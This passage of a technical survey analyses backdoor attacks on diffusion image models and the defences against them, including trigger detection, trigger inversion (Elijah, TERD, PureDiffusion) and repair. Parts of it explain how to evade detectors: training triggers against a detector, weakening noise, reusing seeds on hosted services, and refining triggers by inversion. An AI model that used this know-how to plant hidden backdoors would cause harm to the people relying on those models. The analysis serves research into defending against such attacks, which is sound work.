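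TrojDiff's high score may be due more to its weakened noise than to the picture in it. At γ = 0.6, noise scaled down to 60% with no picture added would already have a divergence of 0.19 (calculated for this reference).

Sui and colleagues also tried removing the trigger by filtering the noise, with a fixed image as the target. Gaussian smoothing cut the ASR to 5%, and a median filter cut it to 6%. But the FID of ordinary images rose from 4.59 to 30.86 with smoothing and 37.15 with the median filter. Both filters make neighbouring values similar, even in clean noise, whereas the model was trained on noise with independent values. Rejecting suspicious inputs left the FID almost unchanged, at 4.63.

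### A puzzling result for patches

For TrojDiff's patch trigger, the white square in the corner, *DisDet* reports a detection rate of 90.4%, which is surprisingly high. A patch 3 pixels wide, the size assumed earlier for CIFAR-10, replaces only 27 of the 3,072 values. By a calculation for this reference, that adds less than 0.001 to the expected score, so the detector should miss nearly all such inputs. The patch would have to be roughly 11 pixels wide for the detector to catch 90% of them. Sui and colleagues do not give the size of the patch they tested.

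Testing only the corner would avoid this difficulty. The patch values are close to 0.9, nearly always between 0.6 and 1.2. The chance that 27 values of clean noise all fall in that range is less than one in 10²¹ (also calculated for this reference). The histogram obscures this evidence because it combines the 27 patch values with 3,045 ordinary ones.

A histogram records which values occur but not their positions. Sorting the values of a clean input from smallest to largest would turn the noise into a smooth gradient without changing the input's score. An attacker could use such an arrangement as a trigger. Deng and colleagues found that diffusion networks can learn patterns in which only the order of the values is unusual.

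### Training a trigger against the detector

Sui and colleagues then took the attacker's role and trained a trigger to have a lower score. They did this before the backdoor training, while holding a clean diffusion model fixed. The search penalises triggers whose score exceeds a target set well below the average for clean noise.

Ordinary histograms don't suit this kind of search, because a bin count stays constant under small changes to a value and then jumps when the value crosses into the next bin. Sui and colleagues replace the counts with a smooth approximation, so that the program can calculate whether to raise or lower each trigger value.

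A second term in the loss favours triggers for which the clean model already estimates the noise in poisoned training examples accurately. Backdoor training then has to change the model less, which should preserve the quality of ordinary images. With 100 sampling steps, the term improved the FID modestly, from 4.51 to 4.38.

After the search, Sui and colleagues train the backdoor with TrojDiff's loss and γ = 0.6. The results were:

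| Data set | Target | Inputs that pass | ASR, DDPM | ASR, DDIM | FID, DDPM (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Horses | 99.9% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 4.44 (4.60) |
| CIFAR-10 | Mickey Mouse | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.39 (4.60) |
| CelebA | Chosen type of face | 99.8% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 5.83 (5.88) |
| CelebA | Mickey Mouse | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 5.80 (5.88) |

The attack success rate (ASR) counts an input as a success only if it also passes the detector. Without a detector, TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger reached 90.1% for horses and 96.9% for faces, so the learned trigger scores 8 to 11 percentage points lower with DDPM. When the target is a fixed image, it scores almost as high as the Hello Kitty trigger.

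On CIFAR-10 the learned trigger's average score is 0.025, lower than that of clean noise, so tightening the threshold makes detection worse. With the threshold one standard deviation above the clean average, the detector rejects 16% of clean inputs but only 2.5% of triggered ones. Sui and colleagues conclude that future defences should not rely on this score.

### Whether the attacker needs a learned trigger

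Raising γ in TrojDiff makes the trigger fainter, which is a simpler way to lower the score. Sui and colleagues compared this with their own trigger, using a much stricter threshold equal to the clean average. The last column was calculated for this report from the other two.

| Trigger | Inputs that pass | ASR, counting only inputs that pass | Success rate among inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
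| TrojDiff, γ = 0.95 | 76.6% | 36.5% | 48% |
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.90 | 59.3% | 48.6% | 82% |
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.85 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 82% |
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.80 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Learned trigger | 80.0% | 64.0% | 80% |

The learned trigger has the highest ASR here, but this threshold is impractical because it rejects about half of all clean noise. With an ordinary Hello Kitty trigger at γ = 0.9, 59.3% of triggered inputs score below 0.031. If their scores vary about as much as those of clean noise, nearly all of them should fall below the standard threshold of 0.067. The Hello Kitty trigger would then pass the standard test about as reliably as the learned trigger, with a similar success rate. Sui and colleagues do not report this comparison.

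### Measuring the energy

A cruder test than the histogram, measuring the input's energy (the sum of its squared values), would catch these fainter triggers. For clean noise with 3,072 values, the energy averages 3,072 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78.

In the attack by Chen and colleagues, Trojan noise is (1 − γ)δ + γε, with every value of δ between −1 and 1. Its average energy is therefore at most

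3,072 × ((1 − γ)² + γ²)

At γ = 0.6 the energy is at most 1,597, almost 19 standard deviations below normal, and it is lower if the picture contains any grey. At γ = 0.9 it is at most 2,519, or 7 standard deviations below normal, and at γ = 0.95 it is at most 2,780, or 3.7 below. These figures and the others on detectability in the rest of this section were calculated for this reference.

The energy test works well here because every value contributes a little evidence that the noise was weakened. It would also catch the randomly drawn triggers from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, because the published formula for them doubles the variance, which makes their energy about 39 standard deviations too high.

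The learned trigger from *DisDet* passes this test too. If the histogram of an input matches that of clean noise, its average squared value must also match. The noise part, 0.6ε, contributes only 0.36 of the required variance of 1, so the trigger part, μ = 0.4δ, must contribute the other 0.64. The values of μ must therefore spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8.

Sui and colleagues' own measurements support this. During the search, the average of the trigger's values stays near zero, while their average absolute value grows and then levels off, on a plot whose axis runs from 0.40 to 0.65. Gaussian values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 would have an average absolute value of 0.64.

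This trigger accounts for more of the input's variance than the random noise does, and δ must often go outside the range from −1 to 1 that Chen and colleagues required. A person would still see nothing odd in a single input, because the trigger looks like noise.

### Comparing two inputs

Two inputs with this trigger have most of their content in common. Their correlation is the sum of the products of matching values, divided by the product of the two inputs' lengths, where the length is the square root of the energy. The random parts are independent and cancel out on average, while the shared part contributes 0.64 of a total variance of 1. The expected correlation is therefore

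0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64

The correlation between two clean inputs has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A correlation of 0.64 is 35 standard deviations from 0, so a defender who sees two inputs this correlated can be practically certain that something is wrong. The defender can run this test without knowing the trigger, the target or the model.

The calculation assumes that the trigger closely matches the Gaussian histogram, and the measured score suggests that it does. An attacker could reduce the correlation by raising γ, which leaves less variance for the trigger to contribute. At γ = 0.9 the correlation would be 0.19, still about 10 standard deviations above zero.

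A small universal trigger added to noise of full strength behaves differently. Suppose that every value of a CIFAR-10 trigger is 0.2 or −0.2, the largest size that Li and colleagues allow in their main experiment. The trigger's length is then

‖δ‖ = 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.1

Someone who knows the trigger can multiply each input value by the matching trigger value, add up the products and divide by 11.1. The result averages 0 for clean noise and 11.1 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the test almost never confuses the two.

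Someone who doesn't know the trigger learns much less from one input. The trigger raises the input's energy by only 123, or 1.6 standard deviations. If the trigger's positive and negative values balance, the histogram divergence grows by 0.0004. If every value were +0.2, the divergence would grow by 0.02, which is still usually too little to reach the threshold. In that case, though, averaging the input's values would reveal the shift.

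The table gives the expected result of each test, in standard deviations of clean noise. It assumes a TrojDiff picture in pure black and white and the strongest trigger that TooBad's stated limits allow.

| CIFAR-10 trigger | Energy of one input | Correlation of two inputs | One input, trigger known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.6 | −19 | 17 | 22 |
| *DisDet*, learned, γ = 0.6 | about 0 | 35 | 44 |
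| Universal trigger, ±0.2 everywhere | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| TooBad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

### A limit on how well a trigger can hide

No working trigger can pass every possible test, because anyone can run the backdoored model on an input and see whether the target appears.

Let a(x) be the probability that the model turns the input x into the target. The ASR is the average of a(x) over triggered inputs. Let f be its average over clean noise, meaning the rate at which the target appears without a trigger. The difference ASR − f would be largest if a(x) were 1 for every input that is more likely to be triggered than clean, and 0 for all others. That largest difference is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which gives

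ASR − f ≤ TV(clean noise, triggered noise)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The limit holds for any trigger and any way of training the model, as long as clean and triggered inputs go through the same sampler. It does not apply to TrojDiff or the learned trigger in *DisDet*, because their Trojan sampler already contains the information that the input is triggered.

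For a fixed trigger δ added to noise of full strength, the distance has a simple formula. The distributions N(0, I) and N(δ, I) differ only along the direction of δ, where one is centred on 0 and the other on ‖δ‖, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best dividing point is halfway between them. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below z, each kind of input falls on the correct side with probability Φ(‖δ‖/2). Subtracting the share of clean inputs on the wrong side gives

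TV = 2Φ(‖δ‖/2) − 1

For a trigger of length 1 this is 38%. It is 68% for length 2, 95% for length 4 and 98.8% for length 5.

A stricter limit follows if the attacker also wants to keep f low. The dividing point must then move towards the triggered side, at the cost of missing more triggered inputs:

ASR ≤ Φ(‖δ‖ + Φ⁻¹(f))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With a trigger of length 3.7, for example, the ASR can't exceed 92% if the target appears in 1% of ordinary images.

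### Applying the limit to published triggers

The limit applies to trigger lengths measured on the same scale as the noise. The two attacks that optimise the trigger on a diffusion model already use this scale, because their search adds δ directly to noise with a standard deviation of 1. Li and colleagues bound each value but do not report the length, so the table uses the greatest length that the bound permits. Truong and Le allow values of up to 0.15 in at most 20% of positions (614), so the greatest length is 0.15 × √614 = 3.7.

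The scale of UIBDiffusion's trigger on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Han and colleagues measured its length as 1.80, but it would be 3.60 if they used pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Trigger | Greatest length | Limit on ASR − f | Reported result | Smallest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, bound 0.2 | 11.1 | above 99.99% | ASR about 99% | negligible |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, bound 0.1 | 5.5 | 99.4% | ASR about 99% | 0.07% |
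| TooBad, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 93.7% | ASR 98% | 4.8% |
| UIBDiffusion, CIFAR-10, as measured | 1.8 | 63.2% | ASR 100% | 70% |
| UIBDiffusion, CIFAR-10, doubled | 3.6 | 92.8% | ASR 100% | 10% |
| UIBDiffusion, CelebA-HQ, as measured | 12.7 | above 99.99% | ASR 100% | negligible |

The last column uses the stricter limit. Li and colleagues report only the MSE, so their entry is calculated as if each image either matched the hat or missed it completely, with an MSE of 0.24 for a miss. The UIBDiffusion entry uses an ASR of 99%, because a measured 100% can't rule out a few failures.

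The results of Li and colleagues are possible under the bound of 0.1, but only if the trigger is close to the maximum size in nearly every position. If its typical value were only half the bound, its length would fall to 2.8, and an ASR of 99% would require the hat to appear in about a third of ordinary images.

For TooBad on CIFAR-10, the stricter limit raises the minimum f from the 4% estimated earlier to 4.8%. For the other two targets, where the ASR was 99%, the minimum is 8%. A trigger longer than the stated limits allow would explain these results. For instance, a change of scale between the search and the backdoor training could have doubled the trigger's length to 7.4, which would remove the conflict.

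For UIBDiffusion on CIFAR-10, the minimum rises from 37% to 70% with the measured length, and from 7% to 10% with the doubled length. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the program added a stronger trigger to the noise than the one Han and colleagues measured. The cause could be the rescaling suggested earlier or something else.

The difficulty disappears on larger images. CelebA-HQ pictures have 64 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so a trigger with the same change per value is 8 times as long. A change of 0.0125 per value would be enough to reach a length of 5.5. Attackers can therefore hide a trigger from the eye more easily in a large image, but a defender who knows the trigger can detect it as well as a trigger of the same length in a small image.

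TooBad's attack on a latent diffusion model benefits in the same way. Its inputs are 64 × 64 with three channels, or 12,288 values. At that size, the same restrictions allow a length of 7.4, which is consistent with the reported ASR of 98%.

### When the attacker can only choose a seed

A high f would also change who can use the backdoor, because an attacker wouldn't need to add anything to the input. If clean noise sometimes yields the target, they can try different seeds until one works, and every input they submit will be clean noise.

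This would take about 21 attempts on average with f at 4.8%, and roughly 1,400 with f at 0.07%, the minimum for the bound of 0.1. A program could easily run that many on a downloaded copy. The attacker could then use the successful seed on a hosted service with the same model, generator and sampler settings. If the sampler adds fresh noise, the seed must also determine that noise.

The tests described above could not distinguish these inputs from any others. But the model would also sometimes produce the target for ordinary users by accident. If this happened in 4.8% of images, they would notice quickly, while at 0.07% someone would have to generate thousands of images and look through them.

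### One input or many

The total variation formula describes the best possible test for a defender who knows δ, but one who does not may be unable to detect even a strong trigger in a single input.

Suppose that an attacker used the same γ as the learned trigger in *DisDet*, but skipped the search and drew μ once from N(0, 0.64 I), then kept it for all inputs. To anyone who didn't know μ, the first triggered input would be the sum of two independent Gaussian terms with variances 0.64 and 0.36, which has exactly the distribution N(0, I). No test on this one input could then do better than guessing, however many statistics it combined. Someone who knew μ, however, would see a shift of 44 standard deviations.

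The second loss term in Sui and colleagues' search could give the trigger some spatial structure, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels. A test for such structure might detect the trigger in a single input, but they do not report one.

More inputs help because the trigger is the same in all of them while the noise differs. Adding up m inputs and dividing by √m leaves clean noise with its usual distribution but multiplies the length of a fixed trigger by √m. The expected energy of the result is 3,072 + m‖δ‖², so an unknown trigger eventually stands out. Raising the energy by five standard deviations takes the following number of triggered inputs:

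| Universal trigger on CIFAR-10 | Length | Triggered inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 everywhere | 11.1 | 4 |
| ±0.1 everywhere | 5.5 | 13 |
| TooBad, at its stated limits | 3.7 | 29 |
| UIBDiffusion, as measured | 1.8 | 121 |

These numbers assume that every input in the group carries the trigger. That would be true in a scenario Sui and colleagues describe, in which tampered hardware continuously adds the trigger to the noise on a device. A monitor that kept a running sum of the noise would soon detect the trigger.

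Their other scenario is harder for the defender. A company lets customers submit their own starting noise so they can reuse a pattern that gives an image they like, and an attacker submits noise containing the trigger. The attacker may need to succeed only once, and the triggered input arrives among thousands of clean ones.

Comparing all pairs of inputs would still expose two uses of the learned trigger in *DisDet*, since no clean pair has a correlation close to 0.64. It would not expose the universal trigger of ±0.2, because about one clean pair in 60 has a correlation at least as high as that expected between two triggered inputs. Grouping inputs by customer would help, unless the attacker used several accounts. The company could avoid the problem by accepting seeds instead of noise, at least as long as clean noise almost never produces the target.

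A company that has the model can also look for the trigger there, because the network must recognise the trigger to respond to it. *TERD* estimates the trigger from the model, then calculates a KL divergence separately for each position, so that positive and negative shifts can't cancel out as they do in a histogram.

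## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A defender who downloads a model usually has no triggered input to test. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) divides the existing defences into tests of the input noise, audits of the generated images, and methods that recover the trigger by optimisation on the model. The last approach, called trigger inversion, requires neither a triggered input nor knowledge of the target.

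Inversion exploits the fact that the trigger must disappear during sampling, because it shifts the initial noise but must not appear in the finished picture. In BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, the network's output removes the trigger and therefore contains a scaled copy of it. A defender can search for a pattern that, when added to the noise, produces a scaled copy of itself in the network's output.

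### Elijah's search at the first sampling step

At step T, a clean network receives almost pure noise ε, so its best estimate of the noise is roughly the input. If the defender adds an unfamiliar pattern τ, the network will probably include τ in its noise estimate, so its output averaged over many draws of ε is about τ. A BadDiffusion network has instead learned to output ε + c_T r when its trigger r is added, with c_T ≈ 0.5, so its average output is about half the trigger.

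Elijah, the method of An and colleagues, searches for the τ that minimises

‖E ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖, with λ = 0.5

In principle, the displacement must stay proportional to the trigger at every step, and a defender could check each one. An and colleagues use only step T because the defender knows the input distributions at that step, N(0, I) and N(τ, I), without running the sampler.

*Elijah* chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1 on some of its models. The choice was right for BadDiffusion, where the formula for c_T gives 0.5025. *TERD* puts this fraction at 1 and criticises Elijah's value as a compromise. This looks like a mistake, because the fraction would be 1 only if the formula contained √ᾱ_T (almost 0) instead of √α_T (about 0.99).

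### An example with two values

Suppose an input has two values instead of 3,072, and the attacker has planted the trigger r = (6, −2). This example, made up for this report, omits the faint trace of the target at step T and sets c_T to exactly 0.5.

If an input x is closer to (0, 0) than to the trigger r, the backdoored network treats it as clean and outputs x. If x is closer to r, the network estimates the noise as x − r, adds half the trigger and outputs x − r/2. For example, if the noise ε is (0.5, 1), the triggered input is (6.5, −1) and the output is (3.5, 0), which is the noise plus (3, −1).

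The defender doesn't know r and tries different patterns. The table lists the loss for each pattern, averaged over all noise, along with the loss for a clean network that always outputs x.

| Pattern τ | Inputs treated as triggered | Average output | Loss, backdoored network | Loss, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1% | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| (−6, 2) | 0% | (−6, 2) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
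| (6, 2) | 97% | (3.09, 2.97) | 1.97 | 3.16 |
| (3, −1) | 50% | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.58 |
| (6, −2) | 99.9% | (3.00, −1.00) | 0.00 | 3.16 |

A search that starts at (6, 2) and keeps lowering the loss ends at (6, −2), the planted trigger. On the clean network, every search ends at (0, 0).

The example also shows two ways a search can miss the trigger. The empty pattern (0, 0) gives almost no loss even on the backdoored network, so a search that starts too close to it finds nothing. The trigger at half strength, (3, −1), gives no loss because it activates the backdoor in half of the inputs and the average output happens to fit. A search can therefore stop at a pattern that only sometimes activates the backdoor.

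An and colleagues start each value of τ at random between 0 and 1. Over a white patch, these values average half the trigger's strength, so the search begins close to a bright, simple trigger. That may be one reason such triggers are easier to recover than dark or detailed ones.

### From a pattern to a verdict

The search returns a pattern for any model, including a clean one, so the defender still has to decide whether the pattern activates a backdoor. An and colleagues add it to clean noise, generate 16 images and measure their uniformity and total variation. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, so it is low when they all look alike. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for noisy images. A backdoored model should score low on both because it keeps producing the same clear target, while a clean model tends to produce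 varied, malformed images from the unfamiliar input.

There are two decision rules. If the defender has examples of clean and backdoored models, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) learns to separate them. An and colleagues always trained it on a different attack from the one they tested. If the defender has only clean models, the rule sets a threshold on one of the measures so that 5% of the clean models fall below it, and flags any model that scores lower. The tests on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models gave the following accuracy:

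| Attack | Model | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | Total variation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.2% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Score-based, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
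| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

The forest's 98.4% for TrojDiff would correspond to one mistake among 61 models. Elijah also detected every backdoor in smaller tests with TrojDiff patches 3 to 9 pixels wide and with BadDiffusion poison rates from 5% to 90%. The recovered patterns usually differed from the real triggers, so a backdoored model responds to patterns besides the one its attacker chose.

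### Attacks that do not fit the loss

TrojDiff's network predicts only ε, and the attacker's sampler removes the trigger. An and colleagues account for this in their appendix by giving TrojDiff its own coefficients for the reverse steps. But their trigger search examines only the network's output, and it still uses λ = 0.5 even though that output should contain no trigger.

A calculation for this reference suggests why the search can succeed anyway. Given Trojan noise μ + γε, the network recovers ε by computing (x − μ)/γ. If it applies the same rule to Elijah's input, ε + τ, its average output is (τ − μ)/γ. This equals τ/2 when

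τ = μ / (1 − γ/2)

The solution is 1.43 times μ for the blended trigger with γ = 0.6 and 1.05 times μ for the patch with γ = 0.1. The search can therefore find the right pattern but somewhat overestimate its strength. The verdict then depends on whether the backdoor's effect appears in the 16 images with the sampler used to generate them, and a defender would not normally have the attacker's sampler.

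VillanDiffusion's version for deterministic samplers should be harder to find. Its training target contains 2c_T r, which is almost exactly r, so the correct output at step T is the whole input, ε + r, just as for a clean network. Changing λ doesn't help, because at λ = 1 every pattern gives a loss near zero on both kinds of network (also worked out for this reference). An and colleagues nevertheless report 100% accuracy for these models with the random forest, so their search must have picked up something this idealised calculation leaves out, such as errors in what the network learned.

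Two attacks designed to evade Elijah failed to produce working backdoors. One trained the network to suppress the displacement at step T, and the other planted it only from step T − 1 onwards. These failures are limited evidence, since an attacker has other options.

### Removing the backdoor

Elijah can also repair a model by further training. Let ε_f be a frozen copy of the network as the defender received it. The repair minimises

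‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + the ordinary training loss

The first term trains the network to ignore the recovered pattern, and the second keeps its response to clean noise unchanged. With these two terms alone, the real trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss, computed on either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images generated by the suspect model. Both sources worked equally well, so a defender doesn't need real images.

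The repair reduced the ASR to zero for every type of model except the score-based ones, where it fell by 96%. FID rose by 3% on average. The changes ranged from a 31% improvement for latent diffusion models to a 17% deterioration for score-based models and deterministic samplers. Without the repair terms, fine-tuning on the same 10% of clean data left the ASR close to 100%.

### TERD's cancelling difference

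Elijah needs to know how much of the trigger appears in the network's output, and this amount varies between attacks. TERD's loss cancels it. Write the training target for triggered examples as ε + d_t r, where d_t is zero for TrojDiff and unknown to the defender for other attacks. The error in the network's noise estimate is

e(ε) = ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε

For the real trigger, this error is d_t r whatever the noise. TERD uses two noise draws with the same candidate pattern and minimises the difference between the errors:

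‖e(ε₁) − e(ε₂)‖ − λ‖r‖

The unknown term cancels in the difference. The last term rewards larger patterns, because otherwise the search could return an empty one. Here λ is only a small weight, unrelated to the λ in Elijah.

This loss would not help in the two-value example. Whatever the pattern, both networks make the same error for every noise draw when the input is well away from the boundary between clean and triggered inputs. The method therefore relies on real networks making consistent errors for a pattern they were trained on and erratic errors for other patterns. *TERD* reports that searches on clean models end close to an empty pattern, which supports this assumption.

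The defender also needs the target image to calculate x_t but doesn't know it, so TERD works in two stages. The first substitutes a random image for the target and uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where less than 1% of the target's amplitude remains (calculated for this reference). This gives a rough trigger. The second stage runs a 10-step DDIM sampler from that trigger and treats the result as the target. It then refines the trigger using both the noisiest and the cleanest steps, recalculating the target as the trigger changes.

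The trained detector made no mistakes when it used both stages. With the first alone, it recognised only a third of the clean models. With the second alone, it recognised all the clean models but caught only 78% of the backdoored ones.

### TERD's two tests

The defender can use the recovered trigger, r, to test individual inputs. The defender calculates how probable an input is under N(0, I) and under N(r, γ²I), and rejects it if the second distribution fits better. With γ = 1, this means rejecting any input that is closer to the trigger than to zero. For TrojDiff, which weakens the noise, the search estimates γ along with the trigger.

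The test of the model looks only at the recovered trigger and generates no images. At position i, the KL divergence between the triggered and clean distributions is

½ (r_i² + γ_i² − 1 − ln γ_i²)

which is r_i²/2 when γ_i = 1. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average of these values. A small patch barely changes the average, but it raises their variance, because the values are large in one place and near zero elsewhere. TERD flags a model if either measure is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models. Alternatively, a small network learns the boundary from examples.

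In *TERD*, this network learned from 5 clean models and 50 models with a single BadDiffusion trigger and target. The comparison with Elijah on CIFAR-10 used 100 clean models and 20 backdoored ones for each of six trigger and target combinations:

| Attack | Elijah: clean models passed | Elijah: backdoored models caught | TERD: both | Distance from real trigger, Elijah | Distance from real trigger, TERD |
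|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 100% | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 100% | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% | 100% | 43.0 | 30.0 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. If the error is spread evenly over 3,072 values, a distance of 20.7 means an error of 0.37 per value, and a distance of 4.3 means 0.08 (calculated for this reference). TERD therefore reconstructs TrojDiff's triggers closely and the other two attacks' triggers only roughly, though well enough to classify every model.

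The input test also made no mistakes on 50,000 noise samples. Both tests stayed at 100% on the larger face images of CelebA and CelebA-HQ, with a detector trained on CIFAR-10, and at poison rates down to 2%.

Elijah performed far worse here than in An and colleagues' original tests. For TrojDiff it flagged every model, clean or not, so the 100% in the table doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The small training set may have hurt Elijah, but it can't be the whole reason, because with thresholds based only on clean models, Elijah caught just 22% to 58% of the backdoored ones, compared with 92% or more in the original tests. *TERD* attributes the gap to the recovered triggers, which were sometimes too poor to produce recognisable targets.

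### Following the trigger over several steps

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) extends Elijah's search beyond the first step. It starts from noise with a candidate pattern, runs the sampler to a random later step t, and compares the network's output there with λ_t times the pattern. The pattern must therefore keep producing the right displacement as sampling proceeds. For BadDiffusion, the derived λ_t is the fraction c_t from the attack's training target. Because λ_t does not depend on the trigger, a defender who lacks the formula can plant a known trigger in a copy of the model, measure how much of it appears in the output at each step, and use the same values to search for the unknown trigger.

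Truong and Le present these values as their main advance over Elijah's fixed 0.5. But their search covers only the first 10 of 1,000 sampling steps, or the first 50 in the later version, and λ_t stays at 0.50 throughout (calculated for this reference). Any improvement over Elijah must therefore come from following the pattern through several steps.

The comparison of Elijah and PureDiffusion covered ten combinations of trigger and target, including road signs, a tree and a house. On average, the patterns that Elijah recovered produced the target in 50% of images, compared with 89% for both PureDiffusion's patterns and the real triggers (averages calculated for this reference). The published rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images.

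The recovered patterns could activate the backdoor without looking much like the real triggers. For a stop sign 14 pixels wide, the distance from the real trigger was 38.8 for PureDiffusion's pattern and 39.7 for Elijah's, yet PureDiffusion's activated the backdoor in 87.5% of images and Elijah's in 50%.

In 2025, Truong and Le added a second loss, which compares the noise-estimate errors for two noise draws, much as TERD does. The original loss alone produced patterns with a success rate of 93% and a distance of 29.8 from the real trigger. The new loss alone reduced the distance to 19.3, but the success rate fell to 73%. Using the two losses one after the other kept the success rate at 93% and reduced the distance to 18.3.

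The 2025 version flags a model if it fails either of two tests. One checks whether images generated with the recovered pattern resemble each other at least five times as closely as ordinary outputs do. The other uses TERD's KL divergence. When models had a backdoor with three different targets, the image test alone caught only 52% of them because their outputs varied, but the two tests together caught 98%.

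### How the three methods compare

Truong and Le compared the methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The "default" triggers, such as grey boxes and small stop signs, come from the original attacks. Truong and Le chose the "difficult" triggers, such as warning signs and larger stop signs, to challenge the existing defences. Each cell shows the share of backdoored models detected, followed by the share of clean models correctly identified as clean.

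| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89% / 47% | 96% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25% / 50% | 12% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43% / 87% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16% / 83% | 65% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12% / 60% | 89% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8% / 68% | 6% / 86% | 76% / 96% |

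TERD's results on default triggers are close to those first reported. Elijah's are again much worse than An and colleagues reported, and worst for VillanDiffusion, which fits the calculation that the first step can reveal almost nothing about VillanDiffusion's version for deterministic samplers. Both teams that found Elijah weak were promoting a rival method, but two separate failures to reproduce its reported accuracy are a good reason to doubt that accuracy.

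PureDiffusion has its largest lead on the difficult triggers, but this is the least neutral part of the comparison because the team that built PureDiffusion chose them. TERD still has a real weakness here, since it missed 88% of the BadDiffusion models with these triggers. The triggers are all plainly visible, so a trigger can escape inversion without being faint.

The poison rate also affects recovery. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD struggled to recover working triggers when the trigger was a small stop sign and the poison rate was about 10%, and that all three methods improved as the rate rose to 50%. This is hard to reconcile with TERD's perfect detection at 2%, although flagging a model is easier than recovering a working trigger, and the triggers may have differed.

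### The same search as a tool for attackers

In nearly half of the 2025 scenarios, the recovered pattern had a higher ASR than the real trigger. Truong and Le suggest that the network recognises the pattern more easily because it contains less visual detail. The same search can therefore be used for the trigger refinement mentioned earlier. In one set of experiments, the refined trigger had an ASR of about 90% after 5 epochs of backdoor training, about the same as the original had after 100. The refined trigger reached 100% after 20 epochs.

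Filtering inputs with a recovered trigger is harder because a backdoored model responds to many patterns. TERD's test compares each input with only one, and an attacker can switch to another without changing the model. Elijah's repair had the same problem. After the first pattern stopped working, a second search found a new one that worked. Refusing to use a flagged model avoids this problem.

### What the defender needs

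All three methods work on the network itself, so they are of no use to a customer who receives only finished images. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Access | Data and reference models | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Network parameters | No images for detection; clean models, or clean and backdoored ones, to set the decision rule | At most 100 updates, each with one network run on a batch of inputs |
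| TERD | Network parameters and noise schedule | No images; 100 clean models, or 5 clean and 50 backdoored | 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card |
| PureDiffusion (2025) | Network parameters; noise schedule optional | No images; several clean models for the KL threshold | About 40 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card |

Elijah's search on CIFAR-10 uses up to 10,000 noisy inputs, as many as a 1,000-step sampler needs to generate ten images, though calculating gradients takes extra computation. TERD's search takes less than 1% of the model's training time. The 40 seconds for PureDiffusion may cover only its first loss, since both losses require about 13,000 network runs with gradients (calculated for this reference).

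Truong and Le also describe a "gray-box" setting, in which the defender sees the inputs and outputs of each step but not the parameters. Their published procedure does not fit this description, because it calculates gradients through the network and trains a copy of the model with a known trigger, both of which normally require the parameters.

Collecting clean reference models may be harder than running the computation, because a defender who wants to check one large model is unlikely to have 100 clean models of the same kind. TERD's detector transferred from small images to larger ones, which makes this less of an obstacle.

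The methods also assume that the trigger is a single fixed pattern that works with any noise. Elijah and the first loss of PureDiffusion also assume that the displacement in the network's output is proportional to that pattern; TERD does not. Elijah's detection depends on the outputs looking alike, but TrojDiff can target a whole class of varied pictures, as *TERD* points out. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) similarly searches for a pattern that makes the outputs less varied, then prunes the parts of the network that respond to it.

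Finally, reconstruction works only if the trigger is in the noise. If the trigger is a word in the prompt, as in the attack on Stable Diffusion by Chou and colleagues, the starting noise contains no displacement to recover.

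## How invisible triggers fare against inversion and repair

All three teams that learned invisible triggers tested them against published defences and report that the defences failed. These defences included further training on clean data, a search for the neurons that carry the backdoor, clipping during sampling, and trigger inversion. Some of the failures have little to do with how faint the trigger is.

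### Fine-tuning, pruning and clipping

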